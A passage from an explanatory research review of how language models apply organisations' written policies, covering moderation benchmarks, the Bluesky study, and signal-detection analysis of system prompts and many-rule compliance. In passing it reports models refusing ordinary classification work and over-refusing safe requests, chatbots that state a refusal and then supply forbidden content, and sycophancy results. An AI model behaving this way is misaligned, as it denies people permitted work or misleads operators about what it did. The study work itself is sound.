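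Comparisons within a single family of models also conflict. In Li and colleagues' experiments, prompt changes that should not matter to a reader shifted the 70-billion-parameter Llama about half as much as the 8-billion one on three of four tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that take images and text and score how well a recorded sequence of actions carries out an instruction. Larger Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models tended to be more sensitive to the instruction's wording than smaller ones. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 steadier and Claude Sonnet 4.6 less steady. Very small models can be extremely sensitive to wording. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), a neutral rewording lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama's score on one task from 0.913 to 0.551.

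In a small 2026 experiment on behaviour rather than exam scores, trainees in AI safety research spent five days testing 14 models on honesty, attempts to persuade users, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They varied the prompts in 26 ways, from formatting and typing errors to changes of tone and framing, and found no consistent link between a model's capability and its sensitivity to these changes. On the sycophancy test, almost every model's score moved more under the variations than when the team repeated the original prompt. Presenting a question as hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in weaker models, though a few weak Llama models accounted for most of that trend.

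The trainees warned that their data were noisy and that almost every combination of test, model and variation gave inconsistent results. They had started from only two or three prompts per test and run each variation four times. Many scores were also close to the minimum or maximum, where a change is hard to see.

### What survives the objection

Most of the newest measurements show that average results stay steady when prompts are reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, reworded 262 questions and found no statistically reliable shift in the overall behaviour of four models. The paper cautions that this does not rule out an effect from arbitrary rewording.

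*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) shows how a judge described as stable can still change its verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 234 items under several prompts, and its agreement with human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.79. The authors call this stable because the margins of error overlap. For a second judge, Qwen3.6-27B, they also compared its verdicts under each new prompt with those under the original. Agreement was between 0.81 and 0.87, so some verdicts had changed. The prompts differed in content as well as wording, so rewording alone might have changed fewer verdicts.

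*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. In four open models, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A phrasing helps on some examples and hurts on others, so its gains and losses partly cancel in the average. The forum can check whether the model's decisions really changed by reading the raw outputs for posts whose recorded decision changed. If the outputs express the same decision in different words, the fault lies in the software that reads them. If an output went from "allow" to "flag", the decision itself changed, and better scoring won't fix that.

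## Do decisions follow when the meaning of the policy changes?

A model that ignores the forum's policy page and relies on its default behaviour will look stable when the policy is reworded. Its decisions will also stay the same when an edit to the policy is meant to change them.

A test on an ordinary policy can't show whether a model's decisions would change with the policy. Suppose a forum tries two models on 100 posts while its policy bans only insults and threats against members, which 15 of the posts contain. One model follows the policy exactly. The other ignores it, but by default flags abuse between members and allows any comment about politicians. Both models get all 100 posts right.

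The staff then extend the ban to insults against anyone. Five more posts now break the rules, including the one that calls the mayor a lying toad. The model that follows the policy still classifies every post correctly. The model that ignores it flags the same 15 posts as before, which gives it an accuracy of 95%, a precision of 100%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 0.86. That F1 is higher than either score OpenAI reported on its public moderation test, yet the model is wrong about every post that the edit was meant to affect. To detect this, the staff need to include posts on which the model's default behaviour differs from the policy and score them separately.

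### Rules that permit what models usually flag

A policy can be more lenient than general norms. If the forum opened a thread where members could insult each other for fun, its model would have to leave up posts that look like harassment. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested over 20 models on this kind of judgment. They wrote rules for four imaginary platforms. Each rule combined an action, such as insult or hate, with a target, such as nationality or religion. The models judged the same 2,000 English texts under each set of rules, and the prompt stated that anything not expressly forbidden was allowed.

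The researchers repeated the test on six of the models with two worked examples in the prompt, one of which showed a crude insult that the rules permitted. The table gives the average F1 of these six models.

| Platform | What the rules forbid | F1 | F1 with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | All insults and immoral behaviour; hate over nationality or sexual orientation | 0.76 | 0.77 |
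| News livestream | All immoral behaviour; hate over nationality, sexual orientation or religion; discrimination by social class | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Esports chat | Hate over sexual orientation or religion; insults over gender; discrimination over disability | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Coding forum | All hate; prejudice over gender or nationality; insults about appearance | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The models did best on the shopping platform, the only one that forbids insults in general. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 there and 0.51 in the esports chat, so about half of the texts it flagged in the chat were allowed under the chat's rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that models often react to offensive words instead of applying the rules.

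These scores somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the rule sets forbid different shares of the texts. General insults appear in 591 of the 2,000 texts, and only the shopping rules ban them. When violations are rarer, precision falls even if the model applies the rules equally well. A model that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 20% of permitted texts would have a precision of 75% if 40% of the texts broke the rules, but 53% if 20% did. That drop is about as large as GPT-4.1's.

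Individual answers give more direct evidence. In one case, the rules permitted prejudice about age, and the text mocked a millennial for being unable to deal with people except on a phone. DeepSeek-R1 called the text a violation because of that prejudice. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the same prejudice and correctly let the text through. In another case, GPT-4o mini flagged an insult, and its stated reason was that the rules did not permit insults, although they did. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are.

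Some of the difficulty may lie in understanding the rules. All six models did worst on the coding forum, where they had to separate forbidden prejudice from permitted insults, and the two examples also helped most there. Letting models reason before answering raised DeepSeek V3.1's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55.

A committee of three language models chose the "correct" answers, and people decided only when all three disagreed. If these models share the tested models' defaults, some of their shared errors count as correct answers. The researchers also left out two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, because they so often refused to classify offensive texts. The smaller one's default behaviour kept it from giving a usable answer to about 94% of the texts under three of the four rule sets.

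### Rules that forbid what models usually answer

Many organisations have the opposite need. A car manufacturer may not want its chatbot to discuss competitors, although the subject is harmless and a general-purpose assistant would compare two cars. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests rules of this kind with eight simulated organisations, including a bank, a hospital group and a recruitment company. Each has a system prompt that lists what its chatbot may and may not discuss.

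The researchers used language models to write 5,920 requests. Some were plainly allowed or forbidden. Others were allowed but resembled forbidden ones, such as an urgent request for a cardiac unit's phone number, which could be mistaken for a request for a diagnosis. The rest were forbidden requests with their purpose disguised. The table shows the percentage of requests each model handled correctly, averaged over the eight organisations.

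| Model | Allowed, plain | Allowed, looks forbidden | Forbidden, plain | Forbidden, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 92.4 | 26.9 | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 92.8 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.8 | 90.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 97.5 | 91.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.6 | 79.7 | 37.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.3 | 82.6 | 39.6 | 18.6 |

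The scores for allowed requests are weak evidence that the policy had any effect, since a general-purpose assistant would answer most of those requests without one. The differences between models are also weak evidence, because they seem to reflect mainly how readily each model refuses in general, and less how well it distinguishes what each organisation allows from what it forbids. Llama and Gemma had the highest refusal rates both for plain forbidden requests and for allowed requests that looked forbidden. GPT-5 was the most willing to answer both kinds.

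The scores for plain forbidden requests may be too low. A response counted as correct only if the model explicitly declined, but the car manufacturer's system prompt tells its chatbot to "politely redirect" such requests. A chatbot that followed this instruction by changing the subject would still be marked wrong. This scoring rule can explain little of the failure on disguised requests. When Choi and colleagues sorted those failures by type for four models, the two open models had usually complied, while GPT-5 and Claude had mostly stated a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content anyway.

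GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which the researchers considered realistic for a deployed chatbot, so its scores may not represent what it can do with more reasoning. GPT-5-mini scored all the answers, and its overall verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 95.4% of the cases they checked.

Stronger wording in the system prompt made almost no difference. When the researchers told five of the models to refuse forbidden requests immediately, and added examples of refusals, the models' scores on plain forbidden requests changed by about two points at most, and four of the five scores fell. A separate filter had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, received the same policy rules and only had to label each request as allowed or denied before it reached the chatbot. With this filter, the systems refused about 97% of plain forbidden requests. Some of that gain comes from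 the scoring, because a blocked request always counts as an explicit refusal.

Even a small model can therefore recognise a forbidden topic, at least when it has nothing else to do. Drawing the line accurately is harder, as the filter also blocked nearly two thirds of the allowed requests that looked forbidden. Like the filter, the forum's model has to label text and has no user to please. It may be less prone to the chatbots' failure to refuse, but it could easily flag too much, as the filter did.

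Training can change a model's defaults. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples from seven of the organisations and tested it on the eighth, a telecom company. Correct handling of disguised forbidden requests rose from 0% to about 60%, with little loss on allowed ones. The telecom company's rules were new to the model, so it seems to have learned something general about obeying an organisation's restrictions.

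### Measuring obedience to rules that oppose the default

Neither benchmark directly compares a model's behavior with and without a rule. Huang and colleagues made this comparison in *Harness-IF*. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with several turns and 25 to 35 rules, and ran every task three times. The rules were the kind that real software projects use, such as running a test after each change or not creating extra files. The results cover 256 different rules, each scored separately, so an agent could complete its task and still break several rules.

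To find the default behaviour, the researchers withheld a rule, ran the task on nine models and recorded what they did. If at least five acted against the absent rule, it counted as opposing the default. Against-prior accuracy is the pass rate on those rules alone:

against-prior accuracy = passes on rules that oppose the default / all pass-or-fail verdicts on such rules

Every model scored lower on against-prior accuracy than on ordinary accuracy, which counts all the rules. Ordinary accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% and against-prior accuracy from 66.1% to 78.6%, with an average gap of 5.81 points. The table shows seven of the 12 models, with gaps calculated from unrounded scores.

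| Model | Accuracy | Against-prior accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9 | 78.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 77.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5 | 78.5 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8 | 75.2 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 69.8 | 5.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6 | 66.1 | 7.4 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 5.9 |

The gap understates the difference because ordinary accuracy includes the rules that oppose the default, which account for 52% of the verdicts. On average, the models did about 12 points worse on these rules than on the remaining ones. Default behaviour can also distort a comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.7 was 3.4 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall but only 0.1 points ahead on rules that oppose the default. Differences between neighbouring models in this test are too small to be reliable, but an organisation with unusual rules might gain less from the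 top-ranked model than the overall scores suggest.

These results also support steering by prompt. Models tend to break such rules when nobody states them, so a pass rate between two thirds and four fifths means that stating the rule usually changed what the agent did. Agents failed to follow 20.8% of the rules that banned or capped something and 23.8% of the rules that required something, so a general inability to obey prohibitions is unlikely to explain the chatbots' poor record on forbidden requests. A better explanation is that those prohibitions oppose the chatbots' default of answering what the user asks.

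The measurements are less reliable than their reported precision implies. An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, was involved in 86.8% of the verdicts. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged a sample again, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts (kappa 0.163, not far above chance). The labels for default behaviour are also incomplete. Only 44% of the verdicts in the against-prior score concern rules whose labels came from the experiment that withheld rules, and most of the other labels came from the researchers' earlier judgments.

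However, the gap also appears without the judge. On the rules that software could check automatically, it was positive for all 12 models and averaged 13.09 points. That subset contains only 977 verdicts on rules that oppose the default, and it over-represents certain kinds of rule, so the larger figure isn't a better estimate for the whole set.

### A real platform's policy

The best evidence that prompted models can apply a written policy comes from a study of the social network Bluesky. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts with text and images and labelled them by hand under Bluesky's policy. They then gave the policy to several vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and compared the models' decisions with those of Bluesky's moderation system, which combines automated tools with human moderators.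 The table covers 1,000 posts drawn at random.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

All four models had a much higher F1 than Bluesky's existing system because they caught far more violations. However, they also flagged acceptable posts, which Bluesky's system did not. Almost seven in ten of the posts that GPT-5.6 flagged were acceptable. A platform that would rather miss a violation than wrongly accuse a member might reasonably prefer its existing system. The comparison is also based on little data, because only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the policy, and Bluesky's system caught about three of them. On another 1,000 posts, all of which Bluesky had already labelled as violations, the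 models and the existing system were almost equal, with F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.91.

The models used the policy text. Majumdar and colleagues supplied it in stages, starting with 242 words that named and briefly defined the types of violation. Adding the reasons behind the policy helped somewhat, and adding detailed rules about what counts as a violation and what is exempt helped more. These rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the details from Hive, the company whose software automates part of Bluesky's moderation.

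Between 95% and 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same whichever version of the policy it received. This result is hard to interpret as evidence for or against steerability, because it has two plausible explanations. The longer versions explained the same policy more fully, so most decisions should have stayed the same. But a model that relied largely on its defaults would also have made mostly the same decisions.

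The researchers asked two of the models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their decisions on the posts Bluesky had labelled. Each model cited only about half of the 177 rules. Many of the others may not have applied to any of the posts, and a model may quote a rule that was not the reason for its decision.

Bluesky's policy covers topics such as pornography, graphic violence, threats, intolerance and self-harm, which most general-purpose models already treat as sensitive. Success here therefore shows that models can apply a fairly conventional policy to real posts, but not that they would change their decisions if Bluesky adopted an unusual one. Majumdar and colleagues list the effect of policy changes on decisions as an open question.

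In the same study, training a model for safety classification made it worse at applying a different safety policy. Llama Guard 4 is a version of Llama 4 that Meta trained to detect a fixed list of harms. On the random posts, it scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's full policy. The ordinary Llama 4 scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

### Which policies do models apply well?

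In all of these studies, it matters how far the policy agrees with the model's defaults. Precise rules also help, as the detailed version of Bluesky's policy did. In *Harness-IF*, models followed 82.6% of rules that set a numerical limit but only 70.9% of rules about the form and content of their output. Rules that depend on a vague word remain difficult. When Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed about whether a Bluesky post was rude or acceptable, two of the researchers preferred the same decision in only 40% of cases. A more obedient model would not remove this part of the difficulty, because it comes from the policy.

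A model is most likely to misapply a rule that opposes a strong default and requires a fine distinction. The coding forum's rules in *GMP* are like this, since they permit most insults but forbid prejudice, and many texts contain both. The forum's extension to public figures should be easier, because it removes a distinction by replacing "members" with "anyone". The thread for friendly insults would be harder, because the model would have to leave up language it normally flags and still catch a real threat among the jokes.

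In these studies, models flagged too much when the rules were more permissive than their defaults and refused too little when the rules were more restrictive. Making a model stricter under every policy would reduce the missed refusals but increase the excess flagging.

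## Does a clearer system prompt improve judgment or only make the model stricter?

When a new system prompt makes a model refuse more unsafe requests, the model may be separating unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately, or it may be refusing more of everything. A test that contains only unsafe requests can't show which is happening, because the refusal rate rises in both cases.

### Signal detection theory

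Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people make perceptual decisions under uncertainty, and researchers now apply it to language models. In a safety test, a hit is refusing an unsafe request and a false alarm is refusing a safe one. The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence that the request is unsafe, and that the model refuses whenever this evidence passes a threshold. Unsafe requests give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap because some harmless questions sound alarming.

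Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With H as the hit rate and FA as the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A criterion of 0 means the model answers unsafe requests at the same rate as it refuses safe ones. A negative criterion means the model has a bias towards refusing, and a positive one means it has a bias towards answering.

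| Prompt | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Stricter | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| More discriminating | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

The second and third prompts catch the same share of unsafe requests, but only the third distinguishes safe from unsafe requests better than the original did. If the forum's prompts flagged harassment at these rates, and 20 of 100 posts were violations, the stricter second prompt would catch 18 violations instead of the original's 16, but would wrongly flag about 27 innocent posts instead of 16.

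Accuracy and F1 depend on both how well a model tells cases apart (discrimination) and where it sets its threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it on most examples. F1 can also rise when only the threshold moves. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a model that graded building damage seldom chose the most severe grade, although 37 of 65 test cases deserved it. Altering the model's internal activations to make it choose that grade more readily raised F1, averaged over the grades, by 0.174 but did not improve discrimination. More detailed policy text often raises accuracy, and this gain could therefore come from better discrimination or from a shifted threshold.

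### Seventy-two system prompts, same requests

The most direct test of clarity is by Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each with a different priority:

- answering directly
- refusing harmful requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on evidence
- following the instruction hierarchy
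- treating quoted text as untrusted
- offering safe alternatives
- analysing harmful text without acting on it

Each kind of prompt came at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt stated when to apply it, and the clearest prompts added a fallback for doubtful cases. Each kind had three wordings at each level, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten open models answered the same 850 requests (600 unsafe and 250 safe) under every prompt. Three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered a much smaller set.

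| Clarity | Criterion c | Discriminability d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.506 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | 0.435 | 2.35 |
| Explicit with fallback | 0.363 | 2.41 |

Each step towards a clearer prompt made the models more inclined to refuse, and these changes were statistically significant. The differences in d′ were not significant (p = 0.136). A model with the averages in the first row would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones. With the averages in the last row, it would refuse 80% and 5.8%. The criterion stayed positive, so the models still leaned towards answering, and some added strictness may have been desirable.

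The kind of prompt had a larger effect on the criterion, which was lowest under the prompts about refusing (0.302) and highest under those about answering directly (0.553). All 13 models moved in that direction. Discriminability also varied somewhat, and was highest under the prompts about answering directly (2.46, compared with 2.28 for clarification and 2.25 for evidence). Most other differences between kinds were not significant.

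Gupta and Tanwisuth summarise these effects with partial eta squared:

partial eta squared = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

Variation here means the sum of squared differences among 312 results, one for each combination of model, kind of prompt and level of clarity. The formula leaves out the variation that other factors explain, so the factors' values can add up to more than 1. The last two columns of the table instead give each factor's share of all the variation, calculated from the F statistics that Gupta and Tanwisuth report.

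| Factor | Partial eta squared, d′ | Partial eta squared, c | Share of all variation, d′ | Share of all variation, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | .942 | 91% | 91% |
| Kind of prompt | .080 | .286 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Clarity | .014 | .188 | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The kind of prompt explained about 2% of the differences in criterion, not the 29% that the value of .286 might suggest, because the models differed so much from one another. Within a given model, the prompt changed its readiness to refuse more than its ability to discriminate. An organisation that needs better discrimination would probably gain more from changing the model. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, found a d′ of 1.37 for GPT-5.4 and 1.78 for GPT-5.5, although it found almost no gain between two generations of DeepSeek.

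### How firm is the result?

The clearer prompts also mention refusal more often. Most of the 24 wordings with a fallback mention refusing or declining a request, even among the prompts about answering directly, while none of the 24 vague wordings does. Some of the shift towards refusal may therefore come from naming refusal as an option, and a clearer prompt that never mentioned it might not have made the models stricter.

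Each commercial model was tested on only 28 to 30 requests. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all the models were unsafe, so a single request could change a model's hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. But the main pattern holds without the commercial models. Among the ten open models alone, partial eta squared for the kind of prompt was .360 for the criterion and .063 for discriminability. For clarity, it was .260 for the criterion and .002 for discriminability.

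A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the first round of labelling and saw only the answers. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 answers, all from the commercial models. Most disagreements were over answers the rater considered safe help, meaning a limited answer or a harmless alternative. The software gave only five of those 27 the same label. It labelled 15 as compliance, which doesn't affect d′ or c because the analysis counts both as non-refusals, but it labelled six as refusals.

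Refusal is also an imperfect sign of judgment. A model that asks what the user intends by a suspicious request may have judged it well, but the analysis counts that as a miss. The prompts about clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47% across all the test material, which may be why their d′ was relatively low.

The formulas assume that the evidence varies as much among safe requests as among unsafe ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this kind of assumption on factual questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and it failed every time. If refusals behave the same way, a stricter threshold lowers the calculated d′ even when discrimination hasn't changed, which could hide a real gain. For a shift as small as the one between vague and fallback prompts, the distortion would be only about 0.05.

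### The same pattern outside safety requests

A model can also be too ready to give in when a user disagrees with it. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users push models towards right and wrong answers, then added a system-prompt rule telling the models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that survived a second check. When users claimed authority, the rule cut Llama 3.3 70B's concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna conceded less to both groups but got no better at telling valid corrections from wrong ones. Only Llama improved at this, and part of its gain may be an artefact, because without the rule it gave in so often that d′, the measure of this ability, could not be estimated reliably.

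Detailed prompts also made LLM judges stricter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten recent models whether answers to hard exam questions matched the correct ones. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers they accepted. With a long prompt containing principles and examples, the share was 52.4%, but accuracy hardly changed. Accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones became almost equally common, which an organisation might reasonably want. However, most of the labels used to score the judges came from the judges' own consensus, so the test may miss errors they share.

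### When prompting does improve discrimination

Gupta and Tanwisuth's statistical tests compare prompts with one another and leave out the condition with no system prompt. Adding a prompt where there was none can have a larger effect than switching between prompts. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested eight 7-billion-parameter models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, matched in form. In one pair, the questions were how to capture a person against their will and how to capture precious moments with a camera. The table shows results for four of the models, with no safety prompt and with the one Meta wrote for Llama 2. The d′ values are calculated from the published error rates, using Gupta and Tanwisuth's correction for rates of 0% and 100%.

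| Model | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58% → 3% | 0% → 1% | 2.4 → 4.0 |
| Orca 2 | 54% → 2% | 0% → 4% | 2.5 → 3.7 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21% → 5% | 1% → 8% | 3.0 → 3.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0% → 0% | 4% → 21% | 4.3 → 3.4 |

By this calculation, discriminability rose in five of the eight models, stayed level in Vicuna, and fell in the two with extensive safety training. The exact values are uncertain because 100 questions are too few to measure a rate near 0% precisely.

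Zheng and colleagues drew a more negative conclusion from the models' internal activations. Harmful and harmless questions were already easy to separate there without a safety prompt, and adding one moved both towards refusal without separating them further. The two findings are compatible if, in models without safety training, the difference was already present in the activations but seldom affected the answers until a prompt instructed the models to act on it. Most current models have safety training, so they probably respond to ordinary safety requests more like Llama 2 Chat than OpenChat. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a safety prompt reduced harmful answers but raised GPT-5.2's refusals of legitimate requests from 2.3% to 13.3%.

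A prompt that directs attention to the right question may also help. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested how well probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, detect malicious inputs. It measured AUC, the chance that a malicious input scores higher than a benign one, which doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. Adding a question about the user's intent raised AUC on eight of nine datasets for Llama, including from 80.9% to 91.1% on one set of harmful requests, and on six of the nine for Qwen. These gains are in what a probe can detect, and the model's own decisions might not improve as much.

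*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tested agents that look for manipulative web design. Assigning the model a role raised recall but lowered precision, as a looser threshold for flagging would. Adding step-by-step reasoning to a prompt with worked examples raised precision by 8.1 points and left recall almost unchanged, which suggests better judgment, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning generally improved safety classification, but that models did better without it when false alarms had to be very rare, with fewer than 1% of safe inputs flagged.

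### What follows for a custom policy

Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts mostly told models how to respond to harm and said little about what counts as harmful, which the models had already learned a good deal about in training. But a custom policy can contain information the model couldn't otherwise know, such as whether the forum protects politicians from insults. A model that applies such a rule can catch more violations without flagging more innocent posts, which means it is better at telling the two apart as the policy defines them.

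Clearer policy text doesn't always make a model stricter. The detailed Bluesky rules that Majumdar and colleagues tested made models flag fewer posts, probably because the rules included exemptions. The Princeton result is most relevant to edits that add no new distinction. If the forum's staff write "take harassment seriously" or "when in doubt, flag the post", they should expect more flags on posts that follow the policy as well as on posts that break it. To find out whether an edit improved judgment or only changed how strict the model is, they need to measure the flagging rate separately for each group.

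## What happens when the stack holds many rules, or rules that conflict?

If a chatbot follows each of 20 rules in 95% of its answers, and failures on different rules are independent, it follows all 20 in only 36% of its answers (0.95^20). A developer who tests the rules one at a time would see 20 good results and might not notice that most answers break at least one rule.

The figure depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent, which is only an approximation. If all the failures fell on the same answers, 95% of answers would follow every rule. If no answer broke more than one rule, every answer would break exactly one (20 × 5% = 100%), so none would follow all 20. The calculation also assumes that a model follows a rule as reliably alongside 19 others as it does alone.

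### Many rules at once

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this with the system prompt of a text adventure game. They added one to 20 rules, each requiring the model to output certain text under a certain condition. The pass rates of all five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, approached zero as the number of rules grew, although none of the rules conflicted and the prompts were not especially long. Real system prompts from two public chatbot libraries contained an average of 5.1 rules specific enough to be clearly passed or failed.

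Newer models can handle more rules, but their performance still drops sharply as rules are added. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to 12 rules, such as avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain words. Software checked every rule. GPT-5.5 followed all the rules in at least half of its answers when given up to six rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so with up to five. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three rules or fewer.

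Vasileva also tested directly whether rules fail independently, using a correlation that is 0 when breaking one rule is unrelated to breaking another and 1 when the two always fail together. The average over 601 pairs of rules was only 0.067. Failures that coincided often had a common cause. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count.

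The reliability of each rule, however, fell as the number of rules, *k*, grew. Averaged over the models, it followed this formula:

share of rules kept = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each extra rule therefore cut the average pass rate by about 8% of its previous value. The pass rate fell about twice as fast for rules about structure, such as making each sentence longer than the last, as for rules about individual words. Asking the models to plan their answers first did not help, and letting them correct themselves or try five times only delayed the decline by one or two rules.

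With eight rules, the models followed 41% of individual rules and followed all eight in 5.7% of answers. Vasileva describes joint success as roughly the product of the separate rates, but that product is only 0.08% (0.41^8). Part of the gap comes from averaging over very different models. If one model followed each rule 80% of the time and another 2%, their average would be 41%, but the first would follow all eight rules in 17% of its answers, so the pair would average about 8%. An organisation should therefore use its own model's rates on its own tasks for this calculation, though a mixture of easy and hard tasks will still distort the result.

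Eliav (2026) tested longer lists in *Prompt Design at Scale*, which has not been peer reviewed. Five models each wrote short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules. Every list included the same five rules, among them a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
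|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

If Claude Sonnet 5 had kept each further set of ten rules as reliably as the first, and failures were independent, it would have kept all 20 rules in 88% of essays, all 40 in 77% and all 80 in 60%. The real figures are much lower, even though the added rules were mostly easier than the five fixed ones. The rules probably interfered with one another, since every required word has to fit into an essay of limited length. An essay that breaks just one of 80 rules counts as a failure, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the models ignored the list.

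The best place for the list of rules depended on the model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of individual rules followed by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several other tests with many instructions, and their results vary widely. In IFScale, models must write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given all 500. With 150 to 200 words, models missed those late in the list noticeably more often than those near the start, whereas Vasileva found almost no effect of position with up to 12 rules. On AgentIF, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, which come from real agent applications.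 On AdvancedIF, GPT-5 with reasoning met every criterion in 77.9% of the dialogues, which were written by experts and have up to 20 criteria each.

An LLM judge scored AdvancedIF, so that last figure may be too high. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a judge model passed 65.7% of answers but a program passed only 21.3%. A judge checking many rules at once may miss some, just as the model it is judging does.

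In *Harness-IF*, a coding benchmark by Huang and colleagues, each task tested the agent on 10 to 27 rules. The best agent kept 85.9% of its rules. If failures were independent, an agent with that rate would keep every rule in 22% of runs with ten rules and in less than 2% of runs with 27.

Errors on individual rules compound less in moderation than in writing or coding. A chatbot may have to obey its rules on tone, length, format and forbidden topics in every answer, whereas a forum's model gives a one-word decision, and a typical post involves only one or two rules of the harassment policy. If the model applies each of 20 rules correctly to 95% of the posts that the rule covers, it will judge roughly 95% of those posts correctly. A long policy still makes it harder to find and apply the relevant rule. In Kutomanov's own experiment, which is closer to this task, GPT-4o mini replaced words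 in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. It could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

### Long conversations

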